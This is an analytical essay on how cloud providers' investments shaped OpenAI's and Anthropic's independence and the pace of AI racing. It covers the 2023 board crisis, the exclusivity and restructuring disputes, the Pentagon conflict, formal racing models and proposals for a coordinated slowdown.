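On November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not consult Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, warned Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

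OpenAI's board wanted a new chief executive, while Microsoft wanted the company's staff to stay together and, above all, not to join a competitor. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but by the next evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella announced the offer on Sunday night. GeekWire puts the cost of matching the employees' pay and promised shares at about $25 billion, and Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, puts it at up to $29 billion. Either sum is about twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI.

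The board gave in within five days. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Employees were already threatening to leave, she said, and the offer made their threats much more credible. Toner lost her seat, so she had a reason to emphasise outside pressure, but her explanation makes sense. Employees who resigned without another job would have risked their pay and shares, and Microsoft was offering to replace both.

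Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, Atkins reports. His offer put pressure on the board whether or not he demanded anything.

Microsoft also influenced who joined the new board. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation and later joined the board. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought appointing the economist Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started these discussions.

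Days after Altman's dismissal, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance and told an interviewer that "surprises are bad" (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, 2023). Microsoft pushed for an observer seat, which would let it attend board meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, citing "significant progress" at OpenAI (Axios, *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, 2024).

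Competition for OpenAI's staff weakened the board. Microsoft moved quickly because other companies would have hired the same people, and employees could threaten to leave since they had several possible employers. The board had legal authority over OpenAI, but Altman and the staff could leave and take most of its value with them. The episode made the board less independent and strengthened management.

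### More computing than Microsoft would build

OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was willing to provide. Altman was negotiating for further investment in 2023, but Microsoft had second thoughts after OpenAI's board crisis, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft prevented it from going to another supplier. In June 2024 Microsoft agreed to an exception, and in January 2025 it gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity.

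OpenAI later signed a $12 billion contract with the specialised cloud company CoreWeave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. It also began Stargate, a programme of large data centres outside Azure, and made its much larger agreement with Oracle. In the summer of 2025 it arranged to run some of its services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

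Microsoft yielded, but it lost little by doing so. It did not want to build everything OpenAI asked for, and The Decoder reported in 2025 that Microsoft had still not fully committed to OpenAI's data centre plans. A computing shortage at OpenAI would also have hurt Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models and used them in its own products. The agreement with Google is better evidence that OpenAI had gained some freedom. Microsoft still had the right to match other companies' offers at the time, so it presumably chose to let a direct competitor have the work.

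The two companies also argued about how they worked together. Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's own AI work, was frustrated by how slowly OpenAI delivered new technology. The 2023 agreement let Microsoft place 20 engineers inside OpenAI. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that they would make up a tenth of OpenAI's engineers.

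By early 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was describing the use of several suppliers as a source of "compute certainty". Most of OpenAI's early alternatives to Azure came from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave rather than Amazon or Google. Oracle and CoreWeave compete with Microsoft for cloud customers, but neither had backed a frontier lab on the scale of the three hyperscalers. OpenAI needed to rent chips from a company other than Microsoft, and by 2025 that company no longer had to be another hyperscaler.

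### Microsoft's veto over the restructuring

OpenAI could buy computing power from other companies, but it needed Microsoft's approval to change its legal structure. In December 2024 it announced that it would replace its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, with a company that issued ordinary shares. SoftBank made part of its investment conditional on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. Up to $20 billion was at risk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder.

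Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights". But under the 2019 agreement, major decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed most of the partnership's money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any such decision alone. Wetter confirmed that the restructuring was one of these decisions.

Microsoft wanted a larger stake in the new company than OpenAI was willing to give. Microsoft's bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while OpenAI's bank, Goldman Sachs, valued it at $353 billion. The lower valuation presumably suited Microsoft because its claim on OpenAI's profits was capped at a dollar amount, which would be a larger share of a less valuable company.

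OpenAI and Microsoft also quarrelled over technology. OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made AI tools for programmers, for about $3 billion. Microsoft owned a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and had broad access to OpenAI's technology under the 2023 agreement. OpenAI did not want that access to extend to Windsurf, because Microsoft could then use Windsurf's technology to compete with OpenAI.

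OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft. Its executives considered a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of breaking competition law, according to the Wall Street Journal report described in Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). Axios noted that this could bring more government scrutiny of OpenAI too. OpenAI could also have declared that it had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's later models. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025).

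Microsoft and OpenAI compromised. A preliminary agreement in September 2025 gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake in OpenAI, which fell to 27% after SoftBank invested. OpenAI gave up the right to declare AGI on its own and agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft approved OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right to match other cloud providers' offers.

Another cloud company could not have helped OpenAI overcome the veto. The deadline put pressure on OpenAI, but Microsoft also had a reason to settle, because it held a large claim on a company that might lose $20 billion of funding. Rivalry probably mattered more to the terms on computing, because Microsoft's right to match offers was an obstacle to OpenAI's $38 billion contract with Amazon.

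### The Amazon deal and the threat of a lawsuit

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI wanted to reach Amazon's business customers, but Microsoft wanted to protect its remaining exclusive right over software access to OpenAI's models.

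The disagreement may have depended on the difference between stateless and stateful services, according to Tom's Hardware. A stateless service keeps nothing after answering, so the customer's software has to resend the relevant history with every request. A stateful service stores that history itself, which is useful for an agent that works through many steps. Amazon and OpenAI were building a stateful service, so they could argue that the exclusivity did not cover it.

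On the day OpenAI announced its cloud deal with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract had always allowed such partnerships. They said Azure would still host Frontier and run stateless requests, including any that came through Amazon. Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon. Microsoft executives thought the deal broke the spirit of the agreement, if not its wording, according to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). An unnamed source close to Microsoft said it would go to court if OpenAI and Amazon broke its contract.

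Reuters could not verify the report, and an anonymous threat is easy to make during negotiations. But OpenAI did not back down, and in April its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that demand through Amazon was "frankly staggering". According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), she called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but complained that it had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are".

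Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on April 27 without going to court. The next day, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said customers had been asking for this "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). Bloomberg wrote that for three years Amazon had watched customers go to Microsoft for OpenAI's newest models.

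Microsoft had good reasons to settle. It owned 27% of OpenAI, so a lawsuit that stopped sales through Amazon would have reduced the value of its stake. Its share of OpenAI's revenue covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, so it also earned money from sales through Amazon. The April agreement ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI and capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. GeekWire, citing The Information, reported that the cap was $38 billion in total.

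This dispute is the best evidence that a rival cloud gave a lab more freedom. In the 2025 negotiations, Microsoft kept its exclusive right to sell software access, but it gave up that right two months after Amazon offered OpenAI money and a large group of customers.

### Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense failed to agree on terms for the military's use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The rule he applied was meant for threats from foreign adversaries, and his decision drew broad criticism, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump also told government agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

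The Pentagon was giving up a product it relied on. Until shortly before, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could operate in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep both its terms of use and its other customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft wanted to continue selling Claude without risking their own government business.

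Microsoft, Amazon and Google continued to offer Claude for work outside defence, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude. Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Brian Delahunty, a vice president of engineering at Google, said he had "no plans" to change anything in his area, and that Anthropic's sales to businesses had kept growing.

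Amazon took the same position but helped its defence customers move from Claude to alternatives on its cloud, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2026). Anthropic would therefore lose those customers while Amazon kept them. A cloud company that sells many developers' models stands to lose less than the lab when a customer has to stop using one.

Rivalry gave each company a reason to keep selling Claude, but the law may explain equally well why they did. Dario Amodei said the Pentagon's notice applied only to Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts, so the cloud companies could obey it and keep nearly all their other Claude customers. An order to choose between Claude and all of their government work would have been a harder test of whether rivalry mattered.

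The conflict is better evidence about Anthropic. Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in the company and could have lost a great deal from a broader ban. Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court over the designation. If either backer privately urged Anthropic to settle, it failed to persuade the company.

### Did a cloud company change a lab's policies?

Microsoft's clearest documented influence was on who governed OpenAI and how quickly it made money. GeekWire's account of more than 200 court documents contains no example of Microsoft telling OpenAI to change a safety policy, hold back a model or abandon a line of research.

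Microsoft did affect OpenAI's commercial priorities. According to Murati's notes from 2022, Microsoft's $100 million revenue target became the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often. OpenAI responded by hiring more sales and marketing staff and developing its business with large companies. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when ChatGPT would have a paid version. Altman asked whether Nadella had a preference, and Nadella answered that "sooner is best". OpenAI launched the subscription on February 1.

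Altman already wanted to charge because OpenAI was running out of capacity, so Nadella may not have changed when it started charging. A financial investor might have set the same revenue target. These exchanges show that Microsoft's money came with commercial pressure, but not that the pressure was specific to cloud companies.

Microsoft's one documented attempt to influence OpenAI's research seems to have failed. Around the start of 2018, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, proposed that the two work together on AI that extended human intellect instead of beating people at games. He sensed little interest from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. OpenAI had already taken its Dota project to Google, so it did not need Microsoft's approval for that work.

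The effect on safety oversight is harder to judge. Musk's lawyers argued that the directors who left in 2023 had expertise in AI safety and governance, and that Nadella's suggestions for the board served Microsoft's financial interests. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". A board with different expertise might make different decisions about releasing models, but the testimony reported by Luciano-Adams does not link the change in directors to any particular release.

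The lack of a recorded order from a backer is weak evidence that a lab is independent. A lab that expects its backer to object to a plan may never propose it, leaving no dispute to record. OpenAI might, for example, decide against buying a start-up because Microsoft would get access to the start-up's technology. Altman was thinking about what Microsoft wanted. In February 2021 he wrote to its negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make them "a bunch of money".

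Suppose a backer is equally likely to have strong influence over a lab or none, and that if the influence were strong, outsiders would find a record of it one time in five. Finding no record should then lower the estimated chance of strong influence only from 50% to 44%.

The absence of recorded disputes is even weaker evidence in Anthropic's case. Musk's lawsuit made private messages between Microsoft and OpenAI public, but nothing comparable has been released about Anthropic and its backers. FTC staff had access to confidential documents from both of Anthropic's partnerships, but the staff described what the agreements allowed and did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally.

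### What rival offers could and could not do

OpenAI gained most freedom where another company could provide what Microsoft had been providing.

| What OpenAI wanted | Who else could provide it | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing, 2024–25 | Oracle, CoreWeave, Google | Other suppliers | A right to match offers, until October 2025 |
| Approval to restructure, 2025 | Nobody | A new legal structure and a free choice of supplier | A 27% stake, a licence until 2032 and $250bn of Azure orders |
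| Sales through Amazon, 2026 | Amazon | The right to sell on any cloud | A share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, and no more payments to OpenAI |

OpenAI's growth could also explain these gains. Its revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and a large customer can negotiate better terms even with a single supplier. But OpenAI had also changed clouds when it was small. It left Amazon in 2016 after a disagreement over terms, and took the Dota project to Google when Microsoft would not pay for it. It had no significant revenue then, but it had other offers and no exclusive contract. Those deals were tiny by later standards, so they only suggest that rival offers help a lab regardless of its size.

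Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is another possible explanation. Nadella testified that investing had meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, August 2026) reported an analysis of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue came from the lab. A company that depends on its partner this much cannot easily break with it. Rival offers make such dependence more dangerous because the lab could move to another backer.

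Rivalry therefore seems to have given labs independence as well as money, though not in every decision. It gave OpenAI more choice over where to buy computing and sell its models, but could not remove a veto that OpenAI had granted in 2019, when the lab had far fewer alternatives.

Amazon's help also came with conditions. Amazon would not have had to invest the remaining $35 billion if its cloud partnership with OpenAI had ended, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. OpenAI was replacing some of its dependence on Microsoft with dependence on Amazon. Amazon soon lost that particular leverage, because it had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. If the other investors also paid in full, Amazon supplied about 45% of the cash from OpenAI's February round.

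OpenAI's spending commitments will last much longer. By April 2026 it had promised hundreds of billions of dollars to Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and had reportedly missed its own targets for revenue and users, according to The Next Web. It can place new orders with whichever cloud offers the best terms, but it still has to pay for what it has already ordered from the others.

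## Racing between labs: models and observations

Another independent lab gives customers more choice, but it may also release models sooner, or test them less, to keep up with its competitors. If money from cloud companies kept Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, it may therefore have made AI development more dangerous. Two economic models relate competition to safety, one by varying the number of teams in a race and the other by varying the price they pay for computing.

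### How extra teams change the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

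The maximum *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. That point equals the whole difference in skill between the best and worst possible teams if *µ* is 1, but only a quarter of it if *µ* is 4.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

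Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*. Winning instead of a competitor is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* teams. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

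Adding teams raises the risk here because each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter. The gain from neglecting safety stays the same. With *µ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but three choose a safety level of two-thirds, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. In each case, the formula for the chance of disaster changes once *µ* passes a threshold.

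| What teams know | Boundary for *µ* | Chance of disaster below it | Chance of disaster above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *en* | 1 − *µ* ÷ (*en*) | 0 |
| Their own capability | *k* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − *nµ* ÷ ((*n* + 1)*k*) | (*k* ÷ *µ*)ⁿ ÷ (*n* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | *e* | 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

When all capabilities are public, the best team always wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team, divided by *e*. At that level, the second team would have to drop so many precautions to overtake it that it prefers to lose. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 50%. Adding a team usually narrows the lead, which raises the risk.

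The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, three teams | *µ* = 4, two teams | *µ* = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

An extra team lowers the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The benefit disappears as more teams join. With *µ* at 4, the risk is about the same for four teams as for three, then rises to 4.0% for five and 6.4% for six, which is more than for two.

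Frontier labs publish test scores and can try each other's products, but they keep their best internal models secret, so they are somewhere between the last two rows. If they know enough about each other for the last row to apply, every extra lab raises the risk, but by less when there are already many. With *µ* at 1, a fourth lab raises the chance of disaster from 53% to 61%, and a ninth from 78% to 80%. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real labs, so these percentages only illustrate the direction and relative size of the effect.

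The size of the lead matters as well as the number of labs. Without Anthropic, OpenAI's best public model would have been more than three months ahead of any other developer's in August 2026. In the racing model, a leader that far ahead takes more precautions, but OpenAI might instead have used the time to extend its lead.

### How cheaper computing changes the risk

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing affects safety. Each lab buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning the race but can make its system harder to keep safe. Using more computing for safety lowers the chance of a disaster.

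The result depends on three numbers. *α* is how quickly safety improves with more computing, and *β* is how quickly performance does. *θ*, known as the safety tax, is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If all labs are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety when *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β* and raises it when *θ* is smaller.

Suppose a lab has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. The price of computing then falls, and the lab buys four times as much, divided between safety and performance as before. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve to 12.7 to 1, a 93% chance of avoiding disaster. If *θ* is 2 instead, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance. The lab uses four times as much computing for safety in both cases, but in the second, better performance makes the system so much harder to control that the extra safety work doesn't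 make up for it.

If only one lab gets a discount and it is large enough, the other labs can't compete, so the favoured lab can win and still spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can make things worse because the other labs remain close enough to race. Jensen and colleagues note that a large discount helps safety less if the lab also wants better performance for its own sake. Real labs do, since a better model earns more even without a competitor.

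The paper names OpenAI's partnership with Azure as an example of a selective discount. OpenAI's 2016 contract let it buy computing from Microsoft at about a sixth of the list price, but the sums were far too small to put Google out of the race. By late 2023, Microsoft was supporting OpenAI while Amazon and Google were supporting Anthropic. Support for both labs is closer to a general price cut than to a discount that lets one lab leave its competitors behind. A cloud monopolist could have favoured one lab, but it would have had little reason to choose the safest.

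Jensen and colleagues also tested whether favouring a more careful lab improves safety. They treat a lab as careful if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. A discount for that lab raises overall safety if its competitor is much less careful and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the labs' beliefs are fairly similar, the same discount can lower safety. The discount also may not raise safety if every lab can cause a disaster, because the less careful lab may cut more corners to keep up. So even if Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, Amazon and Google didn't necessarily make the race safer by funding Anthropic.

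These results come from a computer search over many combinations of numbers and, according to the paper, are not strict mathematical proofs. The model also assumes that no lab enters or leaves the race, so it can show how a discount changes the behaviour of existing labs, but not what happens when the discount keeps a lab alive.

### What the models leave out

Both models have a single winner, but in reality several labs can earn money at once. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when many users disliked some of its models. Its revenue still rose steeply. A lab whose revenue can grow while it loses ground has less reason to take extreme risks for first place than a team that gets nothing if it loses.

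Labs can also share investors. Amazon and Microsoft each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they lose less when one lab beats the other. If this lowered the enmity between the labs, it could reduce the risk of disaster more than having one fewer lab would. In the model, with three teams that know each other's capabilities and *µ* at 1, halving enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the chance of disaster from 53% to 32%, whereas removing one team cuts it only to 42%. However, shared investors reduce enmity only if they can influence the labs, and Anthropic's founders and trustees, who do not own OpenAI shares through Amazon, decide how it competes.

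Selling through the same cloud both adds to and reduces the pressure on labs to release models quickly. A business can switch models in its cloud account quickly, so a lab that delays a release may lose sales within weeks. But the cloud company collects a fee whichever lab makes the sale, so it has less reason to hurry any of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Anthropic's models, so they would suffer directly if a rushed model failed.

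Some precautions help sell a product. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by letting *θ* be low or even negative, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter made a similar objection to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, arguing that teams need some safety for their AI to work in the real world.

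The market rewards safety that buyers can see. A company will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files or leak its data, but it is less likely to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid, since most of the harm would fall on others. A lab can also lose customers by restricting how its models are used, as Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon showed. Competition may therefore improve everyday reliability while leaving the most dangerous risks unchanged or making them worse.

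### Did the cloud companies speed up the race?

Microsoft and Google were clearly in a hurry in February 2023. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, and Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model, the next day. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them [Google] dance".

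Microsoft's investment let it launch so early by giving it access to OpenAI's models, and probably hastened Google's product as well. But the companies were competing over search, and would have had the same reason to compete if neither had a cloud business. Google also had to respond to ChatGPT, which had already been available for almost ten weeks.

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Google had invested in Anthropic in the meantime and may have encouraged the release, but Anthropic attributed it to other developers' progress. The race model also predicts this, because a lab that has lost its lead has less room to delay a release.

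The known examples of direct pressure from a backer are about sales. Microsoft set OpenAI a revenue target before its next investment, and Nadella wanted a paid version of ChatGPT as soon as possible. Neither example shows that Microsoft asked OpenAI to skip a test. The FTC also found a contract term that ties a lab's release to its partner's cloud. That term affects where a model appears first and could even delay its release.

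GPT-4 led for a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and leads at the frontier have been much shorter since. Cloud money contributed to this by funding Anthropic. But Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek also came within three months of the frontier at some point without an outside cloud backer, so leads would have shortened anyway, though perhaps later.

Data-centre spending can help separate the effects of cloud rivalry from those of a general race in AI. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025, according to its annual results. Meta's rose almost as fast, from about $28 billion to about $72 billion, although it had no large cloud business to defend. Fear of losing cloud customers is therefore unlikely to explain most of Alphabet's increase. However, Meta may have been reacting to OpenAI and Anthropic, which cloud money had helped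 make serious competitors.

The deals seem to have sped up the race mainly by creating strong competitors. There is much less evidence that the cloud companies pushed the labs to take risks. The deals may still have put indirect pressure on the labs through spending commitments, which a lab has to meet even if it wants to slow down.

### What a 90-day wait would cost

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that AI companies calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. The finance chief would work out which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash and to employees' pay. A company that finds it cannot afford the delay would know that its safety team has little real power to demand one.

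Anthropic's bills are partly public. By Sean's yearly averages, its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon come to about $6.8 billion every 90 days. Anthropic also has many other suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of purchase and lease commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, an average of $17.4 billion every 90 days.

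| Over 90 days | Amount |
|---|---|
| Minimum payments to Google and Amazon, spread evenly | $6.8bn |
| All purchase and lease commitments, at the average for the year from October 2026 | $17.4bn |
| Revenue, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $16.6bn |

The $6.8 billion overstates the pressure to release a new model, because Anthropic owes the money either way. If it delayed the release, it would still sell its existing models, which brought in $17.0 billion in the third quarter. That revenue would nearly cover the computing bill for the period, though not salaries and other costs. Anthropic could also use the rented machines to serve customers or to test the new model more thoroughly.

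Spreading the minimum evenly also doesn't account for when Anthropic has to pay. Sean explains that the cloud companies earn the money only as they build and hand over each block of capacity. If Google and Amazon deliver most of the capacity later, Anthropic's payments would be below average during a delay in 2026 or 2027 and might be above average during a delay near the end of the contracts.

The real cost of waiting is the revenue a lab loses because it has no new model to sell. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. If a delay led these customers to move a tenth of their spending to another lab, Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion in 90 days at the third-quarter rate. If they kept that spending elsewhere for a year, it would lose $5.4 billion,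 almost as much as the payments to Google and Amazon during the delay.

Growth could make the loss from a delay larger. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, according to Sean's figures. If growth were the same in the next quarter and depended entirely on the new model, a 90-day delay would cost about $8 billion in that quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because existing models also attract new customers and Anthropic was short of chips to serve the customers it had.

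Anthropic has more than enough in reserve to afford any of these losses once. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company bases its computing orders on a scenario near the bottom tenth of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. A lab that plans this way should have room for a delay. But he also warned that customers might go to competitors if Anthropic ordered too little, which gives the company a reason to order more.

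Anthropic's commitments leave it free to stop for one quarter, but make it difficult to delay repeatedly or choose a permanently slower pace on its own. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments, Kahn reports. A missed revenue target would also let Google defer part of its promised investment.

### Proposals to slow down together

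A lab loses less by delaying a model if its competitors delay theirs too. Its customers have no better model to switch to, and the labs' ranking stays roughly the same. In 2026, people inside the labs made several proposals for a coordinated slowdown.

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing only weeks later, as PBS News noted in *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

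In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. He would let the government block dangerous training runs. A lab with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait seems to apply to internal research, so the lab might still be able to sell the model in the meantime. If so, it would lose much less revenue than it would from a delayed launch. Amodei does not support a general pause.

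Altman and Brockman made a different proposal on November 30, as The Next Web reported. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Kaplan replied four days later with the company's own figures and an offer to work together. But he warned that labs could easily game the measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure captures poorly.

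Critics doubt that the labs mean to slow down. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the November proposals for a different reason, calling them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies use to protect themselves from competition.

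Anthropic's prospectus gives the first group of critics some support. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down further unless the rest of the industry does. He describes the company's core business plan as AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. An investor who believed the prospectus would have good reason to oppose a long delay.

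Anthropic's position is consistent, though, because a lab can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why. With *µ* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the three teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of two-thirds, and each can expect a payoff of 0.44. If all three agreed on complete safety, each could expect 0.67. But each team would have a reason to break that agreement, because by secretly cutting its safety by 0.01 it would gain 0.005 from its better chance of winning and lose only about 0.003 from the extra risk.

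The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a responsible officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. According to Sharma, if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other labs' systems already create most of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The rule makes this argument harder to use but still allows it. Sharma asks what would happen if management, the board and the trust disagreed.

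### More labs, and harder agreements

Cloud money made an agreement harder to reach if it increased the number of labs that have to join. Three labs form three pairs that need to trust each other, while nine form 36. A single lab that stays out can also make the others unwilling to wait. Raschka estimated that in December 2026 the best model from the Chinese lab Moonshot was 93 days behind the best public model. If Moonshot kept working at the same speed, a 90-day halt to new releases elsewhere would erase almost all of the public lead.

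Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not fund Moonshot, so their deals did not cause that difficulty. Without Anthropic, American labs would have had one fewer party to persuade, but they would still have had to deal with Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

On the other hand, the money may have kept a more cautious lab at the frontier. Other leaders supported Amodei's September call, and they might have paid less attention to him if he had run a lab in Mistral's position. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a team assesses each model's potential use in cyberattacks before release, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it. If a leading lab takes such precautions and still grows, its competitors find it harder to say that they can't do the same.

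This benefit depends on how cautious Anthropic remains while it races. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a slightly more careful lab may do more harm by intensifying the race than good through its own precautions. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic is slightly or much more careful than its competitors, especially now that its pause commitments are gone.

### The clouds as a point of oversight

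Several labs that rent from a few cloud companies may be easier to supervise than the same number of labs with their own data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries. The companies could protect models from theft, keep records of large computing jobs, check who their customers are and help enforce rules.

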